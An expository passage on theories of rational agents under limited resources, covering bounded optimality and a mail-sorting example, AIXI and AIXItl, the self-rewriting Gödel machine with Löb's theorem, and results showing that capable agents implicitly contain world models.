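Good's rule requires the agent itself to have credences, both about the world and about what its calculations would achieve. The rule is also subject to Savage's problem, since a fully coherent agent would never have a reason to spend resources on a calculation.

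### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to choose a program instead of choosing each action or each piece of thinking. Let V(l, M, E) be the utility that program l achieves when it runs on machine M in environment E, and let p(E) be the designer's probability for that environment. A boundedly optimal program is one that maximises

the sum, over all environments E, of p(E) × V(l, M, E),

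among all the programs that can run on M. Time spent thinking needs no separate term, because a program that thinks for too long acts late and achieves less. The regress stops as well. Whatever time a program spends deciding what to think about is part of its running time, and it doesn't have to justify spending it.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with eight megabytes of memory that plays chess against grandmasters. It can hold any one of 2 to the power of about 67 million programs. Some of these play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

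The definition doesn't require the program to reason, have credences or represent its goals. Probability comes in through p(E), which belongs to the designer. This is close to the position Yudkowsky later took on the AGI list. The definition specifies most of the variables in the theorem Goertzel needed, but not the last one, the measure of closeness to probability theory.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian found boundedly optimal programs for a simple kind of machine that runs a series of decision procedures in a fixed order. Each procedure takes a known time and recommends an action with a known average quality. When the time is up, the machine follows the best recommendation it has.

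If the designer knows the deadline exactly, the best program is the single best procedure that finishes in time. If each second of thinking lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single procedure for which quality minus c times the running time is highest. A series of procedures can be better when the deadline is uncertain.

In one example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds, respectively. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds.

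| Program | Average quality of the action |
|---|---|
| The 2-second procedure | 0.16 |
| The 5-second procedure | 0.25 |
| The 7-second procedure | 0.21 |
| The 2-second procedure, then the 5-second one | 0.25 |

The best procedure finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time, so it is not the best program. If the machine runs the series in the last row, it has a recommendation of quality 0.2 when the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and one of quality 0.5 when it falls later.

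Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has decided, the current one goes to the reject bin. In their simulation, the machine had forty neural networks to choose from, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and the slower networks were more accurate. They proved that the machine only has to consider series of networks in which quality rises from one network to the next. That still leaves 2^40, or about a trillion, series, but a method that fills in a table finds the best one in roughly a million steps.

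At about six letters a minute, the rate at which the sorter worked best, the optimal series used no extra computing power and did about 7% better than the best single network. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more irregular.

To find this program, the designer needs probabilities, including the distribution of arrival times and the accuracy of each network, but the finished program is a list of networks to run in order. Some of the networks may calculate probabilities, but the theorem doesn't depend on how they work, so it gives no reason to prefer ones that do. The theorem also covers only the best way to arrange a given set of procedures, so a better sorter that works in some other way may fit on the same machine.

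Russell and Subramanian showed that the machine can learn its procedures from experience and still come close to the optimum. If every learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and every estimate of quality is within 0.01, the program is at most 0.04 worse than the best program.

### Allowing a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality depends on small details of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser version. A program is asymptotically boundedly optimal if, for some fixed number k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. The main version of the definition requires this to hold in the worst case for all sufficiently complex environments.

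One program can therefore work for any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. It needs to finish the first attempt whose deadline is at least as long as the real one. That attempt takes at most twice the real deadline, and all the attempts up to and including it take less than twice as long as it does, so a machine four times faster is always fast enough. With the three procedures above, this program on the faster machine has a recommendation of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The optimal series on the slower machine takes 2 seconds to reach 0.2 and 7 seconds to reach 0.5.

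The looser standard is less useful for Goertzel's question. A program that calculates with probabilities and a cruder one that makes the same choices can both meet the standard, even if the first needs three times as much computing power. A designer with a fixed amount of computing power would still want the cruder program.

The computer scientist Sanmay Das argues that bounded optimality is the right goal for designing agents, but that it leaves two critical questions open. It isn't obvious how to specify the problems the agent should expect to face. Even after someone specifies them, designing a provably boundedly optimal agent will typically be impossible, because the design problem is itself intractable. The mail sorter avoids both difficulties because its job is narrow and its designer only had to put forty networks in order.

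### AIXI and AIXItl

Hutter instead began by defining the best agent without any limits, then added limits. This agent, AIXI, considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It gives each program a weight of 2^−length, as in Legg and Hutter's score, and drops those that contradict what it has seen. It then finds the plan with the highest expected total reward under these weights, takes the plan's first action and repeats the process.

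Suppose only three programs still fit the agent's observations, with lengths of 10, 11 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. If one action earns a reward of 1 only under the first program, and another earns the same reward only under the other two, AIXI takes the first action, because its expected reward is 8/13 and the other's is 5/13.

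AIXI is optimal only when judged by the same prior probabilities it uses to choose its actions. No computer can run AIXI, because there is no general method for determining which programs would eventually produce an observation and which would run forever.

AIXItl is Hutter's version of AIXI for limited resources. It considers only programs at most l bits long that take at most t steps of computation per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward. Before the agent starts, it searches through all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs it can prove will never overstate the reward, as judged by AIXI's own expected value. For each decision, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate. AIXItl resembles the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, but it requires a proof in advance instead of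 testing the estimates by experience.

Hutter proved that, by this measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the same limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its future reward. There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, so each decision takes time on the order of t × 2^l. If l is 100, enough for about a dozen characters of text, and each program runs for a millionth of a second, one decision would take about 40 million billion years.

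AIXItl is therefore very far from boundedly optimal. It beats programs that use t steps by using t × 2^l steps itself. On a machine that allows only t steps, it could give each of its candidates only a tiny fraction of that time, and an ordinary program that used all t steps would usually do better. It also ignores any program that works well but has no short proof.

The program that AIXItl follows doesn't have to calculate with probabilities, even though the theory's ideal agent, AIXI, is completely Bayesian. The program can choose its actions in any way, as long as there is a proof that its promises are safe. Probability is still part of the standard for judging those promises, because the correct value of a promise comes from AIXI's prior.

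### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and runs a search for proofs alongside it. The designer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the utility it should maximise and whatever is known about the environment, including any probabilities.

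The machine switches to new code only after it has proved that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. This comparison accounts for better rewrites that the machine might find later. Expected utility covers the machine's remaining lifetime, so wasting time lowers a rewrite's expected utility. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms.

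The theorem doesn't show that a Gödel machine makes the best use of its hardware, because it doesn't compare the machine with agents that change their code without proof. A Gödel machine that never finds a suitable proof keeps its original code for ever, however bad that code is. Suppose a new search method has been faster in 99 tests out of 100, but nobody can prove that it will be faster in future. The machine can adopt the method only if its axioms allow it to prove from those tests that switching would raise expected utility. A rival that adopted the method on the basis of the tests alone would improve sooner.

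The standard here also uses probability, which appears in the axioms and in the statement that the machine has to prove. But the new code can work in any way, and the machine could even prove that it should stop using probabilities.

In 2004, Yudkowsky worried about whether a Gödel machine could trust itself. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It says that if a system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. So a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true, because it could then prove every statement, including false ones. But before a Gödel machine rewrites itself, it has to evaluate a successor that will also act on proofs from these axioms. If it can't prove that such proofs are reliable, it may be unable to show that the successor's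 later rewrites will be improvements, even if the successor is almost identical to it.

Some rewrites may avoid the problem. If the new code makes exactly the same choices as the old code but faster, the machine might prove that the new code is better by comparing the two step by step, without proving that the choices are good. It is much less clear how the machine could approve a successor that reasons in a new way.

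### What a capable agent's choices reveal

All of these results concern which agent best meets a given standard. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead asked what an agent that is already good at many goals must have learned. The conference proceedings version is titled *General agents need world models*.

The good regulator theorem of 1970 is an older claim of this kind, often summarised as saying that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that, under its strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that the controller acts without randomness. A controller that always does the same thing could qualify, and it would be odd to call such a controller a model.

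The environment has a finite number of states. An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. The agent always knows which state it is in and doesn't act at random. It is given a goal, such as to reach several states in order, or to complete either of two such sequences. The depth of the goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

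For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent has to succeed with a probability of at least (1 − δ) × P, where P is the best possible agent's probability of achieving that goal and δ is the maximum failure rate relative to the best agent. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent is coherent or has preferences that satisfy any axioms.

The proof shows how to work out the environment's probabilities by giving the agent different goals. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this tells the robot to flash either a red or a green light and then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it flashed red and the door opens at most k times, or if it flashed green and the door opens more than k times. The experimenter repeats this with different values of k.

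| k | Chance of success after red | Chance of success after green | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Green |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Green |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

A perfect robot switches from green to red when k reaches 7, so the experimenter estimates that the door opens 7/10 of the time. The switch alone shows that the real probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. A robot with a δ of 0.2 has to switch at the same point, because in every row the worse choice would fall too far short of the better one. The experimenter only has to see which light the robot flashes, and never has to watch it push the door.

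For goals of depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in estimating a probability P is at most

√( 2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)) ).

A goal with 100 pushes has a depth of 201, since each push adds two steps and the light adds one. With a P of 0.7 and a δ of 0.2, the error is at most about 0.05. To reduce this bound to about 0.005, the robot has to be equally good at goals with 10,000 pushes. Even with a failure rate δ of 0.9, the error at that depth would be at most about 0.015.

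They tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no useful limits on the probabilities. To choose between pushing the door and pulling it, the robot only has to know which is more likely to work.

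### Whether the theorem puts probabilities in the agent

The theorem supports one version of the behaviour claim, that a successful agent acts as if it had credences. An agent that does well at enough goals must act as though it roughly knew the chances in its environment. This goes beyond the Dutch book argument, which allows any coherent credences, however inaccurate.

But the theorem doesn't require the agent's choices to be coherent. With a δ of 0.5, a robot may flash the red light when k is 6 and the green light when k is 7, since the chances of success, 0.35 and 0.38, are both more than half the best available. It then acts as if the door will open at most six times in one case and more than seven in the other. No single chance of the door opening makes both choices best. The experimenter can still roughly estimate the real chance from the robot's choices, so the theorem does require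 the agent to be fairly accurate.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of goals. The experimenter asks the robot to bet on how often the door will open, so a robot that does well must have information about that. Richens and colleagues point out that the agent needs to be good at only a small set of these goals, and that other sets would probably work too. Anyone who wants to apply the result to a real agent still has to show that its goals include such a set.

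Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy (the rule that links its situation and goal to its actions) contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A robot could store its answers in a table that lists which light to flash for each goal. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 probabilities to learn. If the robot has to answer for 100 values of k for each one, the table needs 200,000 bits. Storing the probabilities themselves to the nearest hundredth takes 7 bits each, or 14,000 in total. As with the coin and the tickets, limited memory favours the more compact record, but the theorem doesn't prove this, because it places no limit on memory.

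The theorem doesn't limit computing time either. A robot that stores the probabilities has to work out the better light each time, whereas one with the table only has to look it up. Which is better depends on the machine. The theorem does show that no program can do well at every one of these goals if its memory is too small to hold the information.

The term "world model" can hide these differences. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to simulators, video generators and systems that predict the results of actions. It adds that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model, so a table of lights is a model of the door in this broad sense.

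### Extensions from 2026

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers agents that need to do well only on average, may act at random, and may see only part of their environment. He reduces prediction to bets. In a fair bet, the agent says whether some event will happen after a given series of actions, and succeeds if it is right. He proves that fair bets alone don't generally reveal the agent's probabilities, even if it always makes the best choice. For example, the best answer is "yes" whether the event has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9.

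The probabilities can be estimated from the agent's choices if it has to choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the event has a probability of 0.7, the agent should prefer it to the first seven lotteries, which gives an estimate of 7/10. With K lotteries and an average shortfall of δ, the average squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and perfect choices, this bound is 0.0025, which corresponds to an error of about 0.05.

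The lotteries serve the same purpose as the varying ticket prices in the coin example. Nayebi also concludes that if two histories call for opposite bets and neither bet is close to even, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must lose on at least one of them. But no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must remember a difference that none of its goals depend on.

He also proves that two successful agents that remember only the differences they need will have matching memories, except for how the contents are labelled. But one agent might store a probability of 2/3 where the other stores an arbitrary code that leads to the same bets. The theorem allows both, so it leaves Loosemore's hypothesis open.

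*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes another assumption, that the agent is told its goal. The theorem of Richens and colleagues relies on this, because the experimenter finds the model by changing the goal. If the agent sees only its own history, any information about the environment has to be in its memory.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original proof to agents that act at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. An agent with a δ of 1/2 could choose its light by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. The experimenter can ask the robot to choose between seeing the door open r times in a row and seeing it stay shut once. For the 70% door, the probability of three openings in a row is 0.343 and of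 four is 0.240, compared with 0.3 for staying shut. A perfect robot therefore chooses the openings when r is 3 and the shut door when r is 4, which shows that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

The proof also works if the agent can't see its surroundings at all. The robot can wander at random and press every button it has, and given unlimited time it will push the door as often as the goal requires. The only decision it has to get right is the first, between red and green. It may achieve its goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that this result depends on stating the goals in terms of what really happens. If the goals are about what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing useful can be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

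He adds that wandering at random is optimal only because the agent loses nothing by being slow. If it had to balance success against the time it takes, the result might be false. An agent with limited resources always has to make this trade-off, and no one has yet proved how much of the environment's probabilities its choices must reveal.
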